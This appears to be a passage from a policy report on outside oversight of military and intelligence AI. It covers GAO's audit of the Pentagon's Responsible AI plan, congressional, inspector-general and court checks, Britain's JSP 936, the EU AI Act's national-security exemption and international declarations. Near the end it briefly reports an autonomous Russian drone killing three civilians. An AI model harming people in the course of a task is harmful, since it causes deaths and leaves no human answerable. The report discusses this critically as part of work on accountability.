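One reply is that the gap is smaller than it looks. Many models that agencies buy do not keep learning after delivery, so an agency can test the version it will use. It may not foresee a particular mistake, but it can often foresee that a certain proportion of flags will be wrong. An official who knows that and still lets a flag end someone's career cannot claim that the risk of error was unforeseeable.

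Another reply, proposed by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in 2015, is that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The US Navy already does something similar when it holds a captain responsible for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep, partly because this gives captains a strong reason to train the crew and leave clear orders.

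People who believe there is a responsibility gap can answer that agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If the linguist's case was truly unforeseeable, punishing a volunteer would follow the rules but be unfair. This is a good objection to punishment but a weak one to the other duties that come with responsibility. Even if nobody deserves punishment, a named official can still be required to explain what happened, restore the linguist's job and stop the software from repeating the mistake. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer when the mistake has killed someone, because no official can undo a death.

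Assigning duties in advance is fair only if the person who accepts them knows the system's error rate and has the power to switch the system off. The duties need to belong to a post as well as a person, because military officers often change jobs every two or three years. By the time anyone discovers why the linguist lost a job, the official who signed the approval may be working elsewhere.

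## Outside checks: Congress, auditors, watchdogs and courts

The official who approves an AI system, grants it a waiver or answers for its mistakes usually works for the agency that wants to use it. In most of government, outsiders provide an independent check. When a city uses software to manage benefits, for example, reporters can request the records, rejected applicants can complain, and people can sue.

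Secrecy keeps most of those people away from national security systems. A traveller cannot obtain the test results for a classified tool, and GAO notes that the Defense Department does not have to submit the inventory of AI uses that other departments must submit. Nobody can sue an agency simply for ignoring the 2024 Framework or NSPM-11. A president can withdraw such rules with a signature, as Trump did in June 2026. An agency's internal watchdogs cannot prevent that, and some of their duties may end when the rules are withdrawn.

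That leaves five kinds of outside body, with very different powers.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Classified briefings and documents, when agencies hand them over | Almost anything, by passing a law or withholding money | It needs a majority, and often the president's signature |
| GAO, Congress's auditor | Most agency records, with less access to intelligence | Access to records, but no change in policy | Agencies can agree with its advice and not act on it |
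| Inspectors general | Nearly everything inside their own agency | Documents from outsiders, but no change in policy | The president can remove them |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records about counter-terrorism | No change in policy | It needs three members to function fully |
| Courts | The evidence that the parties produce | An end to unlawful conduct, and sometimes compensation | Someone has to prove harm, often without the secret evidence |

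### The 2022 plan

The best recent example of an outside check is GAO's audit of how the Pentagon applied its own AI principles. The department calls this effort "Responsible AI". In June 2022 it published a plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divided the work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort". They came under six headings that the deputy defence secretary had set a year earlier:

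- **Governance:** set up bodies and procedures to oversee AI.
- **Warfighter trust:** train operators and test systems, so that troops know when to rely on them.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** build the principles into how the department designs, buys and maintains AI.
- **Requirements validation:** consider the risks of AI when deciding what a new system must do.
- **Ecosystem:** work with allies, companies and universities.
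- **Workforce:** recruit and train people who understand the technology.

The plan was meant to speed up adoption as well as make AI safer, because troops hesitate to use tools they do not trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains how the department divided the work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote guidance and oversaw the work, while the military services and defence agencies carried out their assigned tasks and found their own staff. This division makes sense because the Navy, for example, knows its ships better than a central office does. But it only works if the central office has enough people and the services regularly share what they learn.

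### What the auditors found

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, reports that the department's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete as of April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out. The department had therefore finished 35, or about 55%.

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own goals. The department had aimed to finish 76% of the tasks, or about 49, by the end of fiscal year 2025, but seven months later it was still about 14 short. The goal for fiscal 2026 was 84%, and that year had five months left in April, so the department may have caught up a little since.

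The division responsible for the work had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. It had filled three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised.

The services were supposed to share information through the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight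 structure and struggled to find out what others had done. The council has resumed, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

The most serious finding may be that the AI office counted finished tasks but, as Bureaucracy Times reports, had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working. Publishing a toolkit, for example, counts as finished once the toolkit exists, even if some staff can't use it. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the riskiest work takes place.

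The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, so the weaknesses predate the current push for speed, which may make them harder to fix. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed what "Responsible AI" means. GAO reports that it must now use models free of suppliers' usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. An office could therefore report progress on "Responsible AI" by removing a contractual limit, though doing so has little to do with whether a model is reliable.

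### Ten projects up close

Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do its formal requirements match any of the six Responsible AI headings? | Four said none did |
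| Will someone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The first answer matters because developers build to the formal requirements and testers check against them. If the requirements for a target-recognition system cover its range and speed but not misidentified civilians, the system can pass every required test without anyone measuring that error. These answers are consistent with what officials said elsewhere in the audit, that AI weapons projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

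The ten did better at setting up committees. Nine had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish actual oversight activities. The Air Force also said that suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, a problem no committee can solve by itself.

GAO warned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Officials knew of 378 AI uses in February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. EconoTimes reports that officials thought the true total was probably higher. Unless the department has a full count of its AI systems, it cannot tell how many meet its rules.

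### When the department agrees

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. GAO still lists both as open and has not published a completion date.

The department's record suggests that getting the charter will be easier than getting the staff. After an earlier GAO review, the AI office issued a new strategy in 2023 and a process for checking each year whether the strategy needed updating, and GAO closed the related recommendation as met. GAO had also asked the department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department only partly agreed, said it would need more money, and had provided no update by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on the workforce and collaboration.

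GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. It cannot order agencies to act. This audit took two years, and agencies carry out roughly 70% of GAO's recommendations within four years. That rate is respectable for advice, but the process is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

Auditors' methods also limit what they can find. By interviewing officials and reading documents, they can learn that nobody is monitoring a system, but they are much less likely to learn that it mistakes schools for barracks, because that takes technical tests on realistic data. The Pentagon's operational test office does such work for weapons, but it has lost much of its staff.

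### What Congress can force

Congress has the strongest powers of any outside body. It can write rules that bind every agency, refuse to pay for a programme and demand testimony. A Senate committee requested the GAO audit in a report accompanying the fiscal 2025 defence bill.

Individual members of Congress have much less power. Senator Gallego, for instance, could not compel a reply to his letter about autonomous weapons. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees and may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

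Congress gets more attention by withholding money than by sending letters. In the fiscal 2026 defence act, it held back a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the department gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Congress could likewise hold back part of an office's budget until the office delivers a list of its high-impact AI systems and their error rates. But members can only ask for records they know or suspect exist. They could demand the boat videos because the strikes were public, whereas few members will know that an agency has begun to score travellers with a new model.

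### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Members of Congress who want rules on military AI usually try to put them in the annual defence authorisation act, because it has passed every year for more than six decades. Separate bills are much less likely to pass. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one such bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on 2 June to provide for "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Defense Department, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee.

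That committee reported its version of the defence bill on 16 June, and the full House passed its own on 22 July. The Senate draft contained the nuclear launch ban that the Arms Control Association described, and the House draft contained the extension of Directive 3000.09 to targeting software.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published negotiated text based on both chambers' bills. The House released its text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. The bill cannot become law until both chambers pass identical text and send it to the president, so neither the nuclear ban nor the rule on targeting software was binding on 8 December. Negotiators often drop or soften a provision that began in one chamber, so its appearance in a summer draft is weak evidence that it will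 become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does include several sections that bear on the oversight of AI:

- Section 212 covers deputy directors for the operational test office and the "availability of annual reports". The office had removed its links to those reports in July.
- Section 217 covers a repository for test and evaluation, along with regional test hubs.
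- Section 218 would change the requirement for an alternative testing route for certain weapons programmes.
- Section 226 sets requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships.
- Section 234 creates a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems.

These sections mostly concern testing, equipment and security. None of their titles mentions civil liberties, bias or the people an AI system might harm. A rule on those subjects could still appear elsewhere in the bill, which has nine divisions.

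One of those divisions is the year's intelligence authorisation act, which gives Congress a chance to write the post of community-wide Chief AI Officer into law. The bill comes with a joint explanatory statement. Committees often use these statements to request briefings and reports, and agencies usually comply because the same committees write the next year's bill. Such a request could get Congress an AI inventory even if no binding rule passes.

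### Inspectors general

Most large agencies have an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, misconduct and broken rules. Inspectors general have security clearances and a legal right to their agency's records, so they can read test results and logs that a traveller cannot. They can subpoena documents from contractors, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. They also take complaints from staff, so an employee who noticed the same false match three times could report it to them without breaking any secrecy rule.

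The Justice Department's inspector general used this access in 2019 to find 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The office then checked the files behind a sample of other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 that it reviewed. Defendants and journalists could not have done this because the applications were secret. The FBI changed its procedures, and the surveillance court demanded explanations. An inspector general could review AI-generated watchlist entries in the same way, by taking a sample and tracing each claim back to its source.

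But the law gives agency heads some control over these inquiries. A defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing operational plans or intelligence matters on national security grounds, although Congress has to be told. The CIA director has a similar power. Either could block a review of a targeting tool or an intelligence model.

The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

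The offices kept working. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general published a report concluding that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of a military strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had refused to be interviewed, and he kept his job. The public learned what had happened, but the inspector general had no power to penalize him.

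### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats, and no more than three members can be from one party. The board can see classified records, interview officials, publish findings, and advise Congress and the president, but it cannot order an agency to stop a programme.

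The board's remit would cover the engineer's terrorism score, but probably not models used to find leakers or to plan cyberattacks on a foreign navy, because neither task is mainly about terrorism.

Its biggest success came in January 2014, when it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A majority of the board concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Only people with access to the secret files could have established that. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. But the board looked into the programme only after Edward Snowden leaked its existence to the press in 2013. An advisory body can be very good at testing a government's claims about a programme it knows about, yet poor at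 discovering programmes that haven't been disclosed.

In 2023 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended requiring court approval for most searches for Americans' messages in the Section 702 database, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House the next year.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so the board was left with one Republican member, two short of a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue findings as a board or open new projects. Its staff can finish existing work, and in 2025 they published a report on face recognition at airport checkpoints.

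That weakness is especially a problem for AI, because the board was one of very few bodies with both security clearances and a specific duty to consider civil liberties. GAO and the inspectors general can do some of its work, but they have far wider responsibilities and may choose not to.

### Proving harm in court

A court is the only outside body in the table that can directly order an agency to release someone, correct a record or stop a programme. Before the court considers whether the agency broke the law, the person suing has to show "standing", meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

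People who suspect secret surveillance often fail at this stage. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who spoke to likely foreign targets challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to. Government lawyers had assured the justices that prosecutors would tell defendants if they used evidence from this surveillance against them, but prosecutors had not been doing so. The Justice Department began sending notices later that year. Agron Hasbajrami, the defendant in the Brooklyn case, received his after he had pleaded guilty, and the ruling on the searches came more than a decade after his arrest.

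Another case involved errors much like a faulty watchlist match. The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other threats. The service wrongly marked 8,185 members of a class action as possible matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), again by five votes to four, the Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the alerts only from the 1,853 people whose reports the company had sent to a business. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but the Court held that it had not harmed them because nobody else had seen it.

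By that reasoning, the engineer who spent a night in a holding room could show an injury. A traveller whom the same model had wrongly scored, but whom no officer had yet stopped, might have to wait until the score harmed them before suing. Companies can show an injury more easily. Anthropic sued ten days after the president's order against it, because it knew exactly what the government had done and what the ban would cost.

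The engineer also could not win just by showing that the agency had skipped a test required by a presidential memorandum. The claim would need a firmer legal basis, such as the Constitution, a privacy statute or the law that bars agencies from acting arbitrarily. The linguist who lost access to classified information would have an even weaker case, because courts have generally refused since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to second-guess the government's judgment about who can be trusted with secrets, though they may still hear some constitutional claims.

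### State secrets

Someone who can prove an injury may still lose if the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the case cannot safely continue without it, the judge may dismiss the whole lawsuit.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment, so the privilege had protected the Air Force from embarrassment at least as much as it had protected any secret.

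Judges have used the privilege to end modern surveillance cases too. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to the NSA's collection of internet traffic, even though the foundation gave technical reasons why the agency must have copied some of its messages. An AI case would raise the same problem. The engineer's lawyers would want the model's error rates, its data sources and the reason for the score to show that the model is unreliable. The government could reply that the same information would be useful to terrorists.

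That reply has some force, but much less for some kinds of evidence than for others. A list of the signals that raise a score could help someone evade the system, while an overall false alarm rate would be of little use to a terrorist. A judge could also read the secret material privately, or appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue for the engineer, though courts differ in how willing they are to take such steps.

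### Cases that worked

Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows that a determined person can win a court challenge to a watchlist error. Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University when police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because her name was on the No Fly List. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, invoking state secrets. When the FBI agent who had nominated her for the list gave evidence in 2013, it emerged that he had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. In January 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

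It took nine years and a trial to fix a clerical error, even though the person who filled in the form could be questioned about it. If the error had come from a model's score, the lawyers might have found nobody who could explain it, unless the agency had kept records of the model's version, the data and what the officer saw.

Lawsuits can also change procedures for people who never sue. In 2014 a judge in Oregon ruled that the government's method of handling complaints about the No Fly List was unconstitutional. Officials then began telling citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list, and sometimes why. The change did not extend to other watchlists, but it shows that agencies can reveal more than they once said was safe.

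The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids the problem of secret evidence because it works in secret and its judges see classified material. In 2011 it learned that one kind of NSA collection was gathering as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. It ruled the practice unlawful, and the NSA changed its procedures and deleted data. But the court had approved the programme for years before the government disclosed the problem. The court could review AI in a similar way only where a model searches data that the court already supervises, and it would depend on agencies to explain accurately how the model works.

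### Putting the rules into law

A statute would solve the problem that ended the 2024 Framework, since a president cannot repeal a law alone. It could also give people a right to sue, pay for testers and require reports to Congress. The case against it is that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. In 1986 it let investigators obtain emails without a full search warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days, on the assumption that people would by then have abandoned them. Cheap storage made that assumption wrong within a few years. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the practice was unconstitutional, yet the old wording stayed in the statute. A legal definition of a dangerous AI model written today could become outdated even faster.

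Presidents also break statutes, often without consequence. Trump ignored the notice rule when he dismissed the inspectors general. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration exchanged five Guantánamo Bay prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. GAO concluded that this was unlawful, but nobody was punished.

Executive policy can last when successive presidents find it useful. Every president since Gerald Ford has kept a ban on assassination that exists only in an executive order, and Directive 3000.09 has been in place since 2012. The Framework had no such record, and its main duties took effect under a president who had not chosen them.

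Congress found a workable compromise when it regulated interrogation. In 2009 Obama ordered interrogators to use only the methods in a published Army manual. A successor could have cancelled that order in a day, so in 2015 Congress made it law. The statute refers to the manual instead of listing the permitted methods, and it requires the Defense Department to review the manual every three years and keep it public. Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but under that law he could not have done so by executive order alone.

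Congress could treat AI in the same way. It could require agencies to test a high-impact system before use, measure its errors, report serious incidents, and tell people when AI contributed to their detention or dismissal, unless a cleared reviewer agreed that secrecy was necessary. Officials would set the testing methods and error limits in a manual and update it every year. The law would protect the duties that should not depend on who is president, while the manual would let officials change technical details quickly. Someone outside the agency would still need the clearance, staff and technical skill to check the results.

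## How other governments and alliances set their rules

Britain and NATO govern military AI through policies, which officials can rewrite quickly. The European Union passed an AI law, but it exempts military and national security uses. These rules differ in what they ban, who approves a risky use, how they treat bias and human oversight, what officials publish, and what happens after a breach.

### Britain's defence directive

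The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, covers uses of AI ranging from target recognition to language models in human resources. It excludes search engines and low-risk use of ordinary office tools.

The directive bans nothing by name. The ministry holds that a system's compliance depends on how it works, not on what it does, so almost any idea could be acceptable with enough human control. This avoids a weakness in the American bans, where a word such as "solely" let slightly different projects fall outside the ban. But it gives a junior official no clear rule to cite. Someone who objects to software that guesses soldiers' emotions has to show that the specific product is too risky, and has to do so again for each similar product.

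Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation responsible, such as the Army |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

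The rating measures the risk that would remain if the safeguards were "in place and working as intended", an assumption that can make a project look safer than it is. Suppose the Army wants software that suggests buildings to attack. The team first rates the danger of hitting a school as severe, then lowers the rating to moderate after adding a rule that an analyst must check every building. The Army can now approve the tool itself. But if the analysts catch only a third of the software's errors, the decision should have gone to someone more senior. The ministry could prevent this by letting teams count a safeguard only when they have evidence that it works.

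Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that competent people hold the necessary duties. Its board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it after assessing the extra risk. The directive sets no time limit on tailoring, whereas a waiver under the 2024 Framework lasted a year at most.

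Teams have to examine their data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and plan how to monitor and reduce any harm. They must also show that people remain accountable for what the system does. If the system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, they must halt it safely until they can manage the danger.

JSP 936 sets no penalties, but it requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being. British courts can also hold a department to its published policies unless it has a good reason to depart from them. That could give an injured person slightly more to argue than an American would have had under the Framework, which expressly created no enforceable rights.

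### How the directive is working

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first yearly statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed responsible officers, and more than half had introduced ethics guidance and training. The ministry described its progress as "formative" and found that a shortage of qualified staff was the biggest challenge across all the statements. The summary does not report how many systems officials had refused, delayed or halted, so it is good evidence of new posts and training but not of safer systems.

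Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. The ministry has an ethics panel that includes critics, but the panel only gives advice, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel* page. The panel's chair, the second permanent secretary, also approves the riskiest projects. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool that the ministry's science laboratory helped create. In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK lists British military AI programmes, including Project Asgard for Army strikes, and complains that the ministry refused to give details.

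The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI generates, according to its response to a freedom of information request, reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). JSP 936 requires documents to state when AI helped to produce them, although low-risk office tools are exempt. The ministry can have this rule without tracking AI use centrally, but it then cannot easily tell whether staff follow it.

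Britain also depends on technology it does not control. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe fears in Westminster that American suppliers could use a "kill switch", and call for mandatory testing and more openness. These fears have some basis. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (Fudan University, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and that the company cut off access worldwide while it sought a solution. An approval process can make a British officer answerable for a model, but does not guarantee continued access to it.

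### Oversight of Britain's intelligence agencies

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives Britain's intelligence agencies much firmer outside supervision than JSP 936 gives its armed forces. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ generally need a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a large set of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant, and a serving or retired senior judge must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors can then check how the agency uses the data.

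A British agency that bought several months of phone location records would normally need a warrant to keep them, because British rules apply however the agency obtained the data. This closes much of the gap that American data brokers have opened. The rules do not cover the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence staff in the same way. In 2024 Parliament relaxed them for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The agencies wanted this change partly to make it easier to train machine-learning tools.

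The judge approves the use of the data but not the model that analyses it. An agency with a valid warrant might therefore replace a simple search tool with one that infers people's religion, and the commissioner might not learn of it until the next inspection. The agency must still show that examining the data is necessary and proportionate, which gives inspectors grounds to object.

People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which reviews secret evidence and can order agencies to pay compensation or destroy records. They do not have to prove that an agency watched them, whereas the American plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not prove this. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years by failing to delete it properly, but it declined to cancel the warrants. The commissioner, who like the American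 surveillance court depends partly on agencies to report their own mistakes, learned of the problem only when MI5 disclosed it in 2019.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes being able to switch a system off
- bias mitigation

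NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI contain no list of banned uses and no approval procedure. Each country applies them through its own rules, and NATO cannot fine a member that ignores them. The alliance's Data and AI Review Board was developing a certification standard when Britain issued JSP 936, its policy on AI in defence, but the standard would not give NATO control over a member's weapons.

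Allies can accept the same principles and still set different rules. The United States allows lethal autonomous weapons, though some require senior review first. France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the defence ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

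That is too harsh on the policy as a whole, which does have named officers and a duty to halt dangerous systems, but it is fairer about the central phrase. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a drone that investigates a target found by satellite and instantly sends its coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved in the attack. Under the published wording, British officials could either reject such a system or argue that people were sufficiently involved when they designed it and limited where it could operate.

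The differences matter most when allies fight together. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Australia's partners use three different formulas for human oversight. Before British forces use an ally's AI, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. This rule is sensible but hard to apply if an American program supplies a list of targets and the program's maker will not reveal the training data. The speed of modern targeting adds to the pressure. RUSI reports that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds.

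### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most detailed general AI law in force in Europe. Some of its bans resemble those in the 2024 Framework. It forbids companies and public bodies from inferring people's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data, with limited exceptions, and forbids police from using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public authorities.

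The Act does not apply to systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers any kind of organisation, including a private contractor working for a spy agency. The word "exclusively" matters when a system also has a civilian or police purpose. An introductory note, which guides interpretation of the Act, explains how to treat these mixed cases.

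| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells face recognition only to armies | No |
| A company sells the same product to armies and police | Yes, to the product and its police use, but not to the armies' use |
| Police borrow an army-only system to search a crowd | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
| An intelligence agency uses a product built for police | Not to that use |

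If the engineer in the invented airport case had landed in Europe, the rules would depend on what the score was for. Assessing the risk a traveller poses is normally a high-risk use under the Act, which brings duties on testing, data and human oversight. An intelligence service using the same software to look for foreign agents would have none of those duties.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their "national security interests", on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. According to the accompanying explanation, the convention still covers ordinary police work as long as national security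 is not at stake, and it covers dual-purpose systems to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than national security. A government must remedy any breach of its obligations, but the convention sets no fines.

### Is it right to leave the field out?

The EU had a legal reason to exempt military and national security uses from its AI Act. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member country, so a law that told spy agencies how to test their models might not have survived in court. The Act also works much like product safety law. Its inspectors check whether something is fit for sale, and they are poorly placed to judge whether an air strike was proportionate, which the law of war already covers. Inspectors would also need security clearances, and publishing a targeting system's weaknesses could help an enemy.

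Critics of the national security exemption in the EU's AI Act say that "national security" has no fixed meaning. A government might use the label for software used to watch climate protesters or journalists. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that merely invoking national security does not free a government from EU law when it makes phone companies hand over customers' data. The Act's exemption is nevertheless broad, covering private firms as well as state agencies. Campaigners such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wanted a case-by-case test instead.

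The argument for excluding national security from the EU's AI Act is convincing for weapons but much weaker for domestic surveillance, where a model can do the same harm whichever agency runs it. A field excluded from a general law can still have detailed rules of its own. EU members could write such rules for national security, as the United States did in 2024, but the Act does not require them to.

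Human rights law still sets some limits. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception lacked proper safeguards, including independent approval at the start. Such rulings can force a government to change its procedures, but they come years later and do not specify what error rate an engineer should accept.

### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is the closest international equivalent to the American approach. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. By late 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

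Endorsing governments promise to review the legality of new AI capabilities, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and take steps against unintended bias. They also promise to train staff about automation bias, test systems for defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The November text omits the February draft's call for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions.

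The declaration is not legally binding, bans no use of AI and has no inspectors. A government that breaks its promises faces only criticism. The United States wrote it, and the 2024 Framework made it binding policy for American agencies. Since the Framework's rescission, American officials are no longer under a presidential order to follow the declaration. The rescission did not itself withdraw the American endorsement, and the Trump administration does not appear to have announced a withdrawal. Several of the promises also remain in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and other governments can still cite the declaration in talks with Washington.

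### Summits and UN votes

Diplomatic support for even non-binding texts has fallen. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's text in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, initially signed its text.

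The 20 principles they signed were modest. Governments affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons, supported clear chains of command, testing and training, and agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". More have joined since, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine.

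The United States and China both declined to endorse the text. So far, 24 of NATO's 32 members have endorsed it, and the eight that have not include Poland and the three Baltic states. RSIS doubts there will be another summit and thinks any future one must do more than produce a document.

The United States has also changed its position at the United Nations. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a similar resolution by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. A separate resolution on military AI in general passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea opposed.

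These resolutions keep the subject on the UN's agenda but do not bind anyone. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none is in force. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented deaths of this kind in the war.

### China's stated position

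In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on governments, especially the major powers, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It also said that people should keep control of weapons and bear responsibility for their use.

A Chinese working paper of July 2022 was more specific. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with five characteristics:

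1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any stage of their operation.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They attack indiscriminately.
5. They learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

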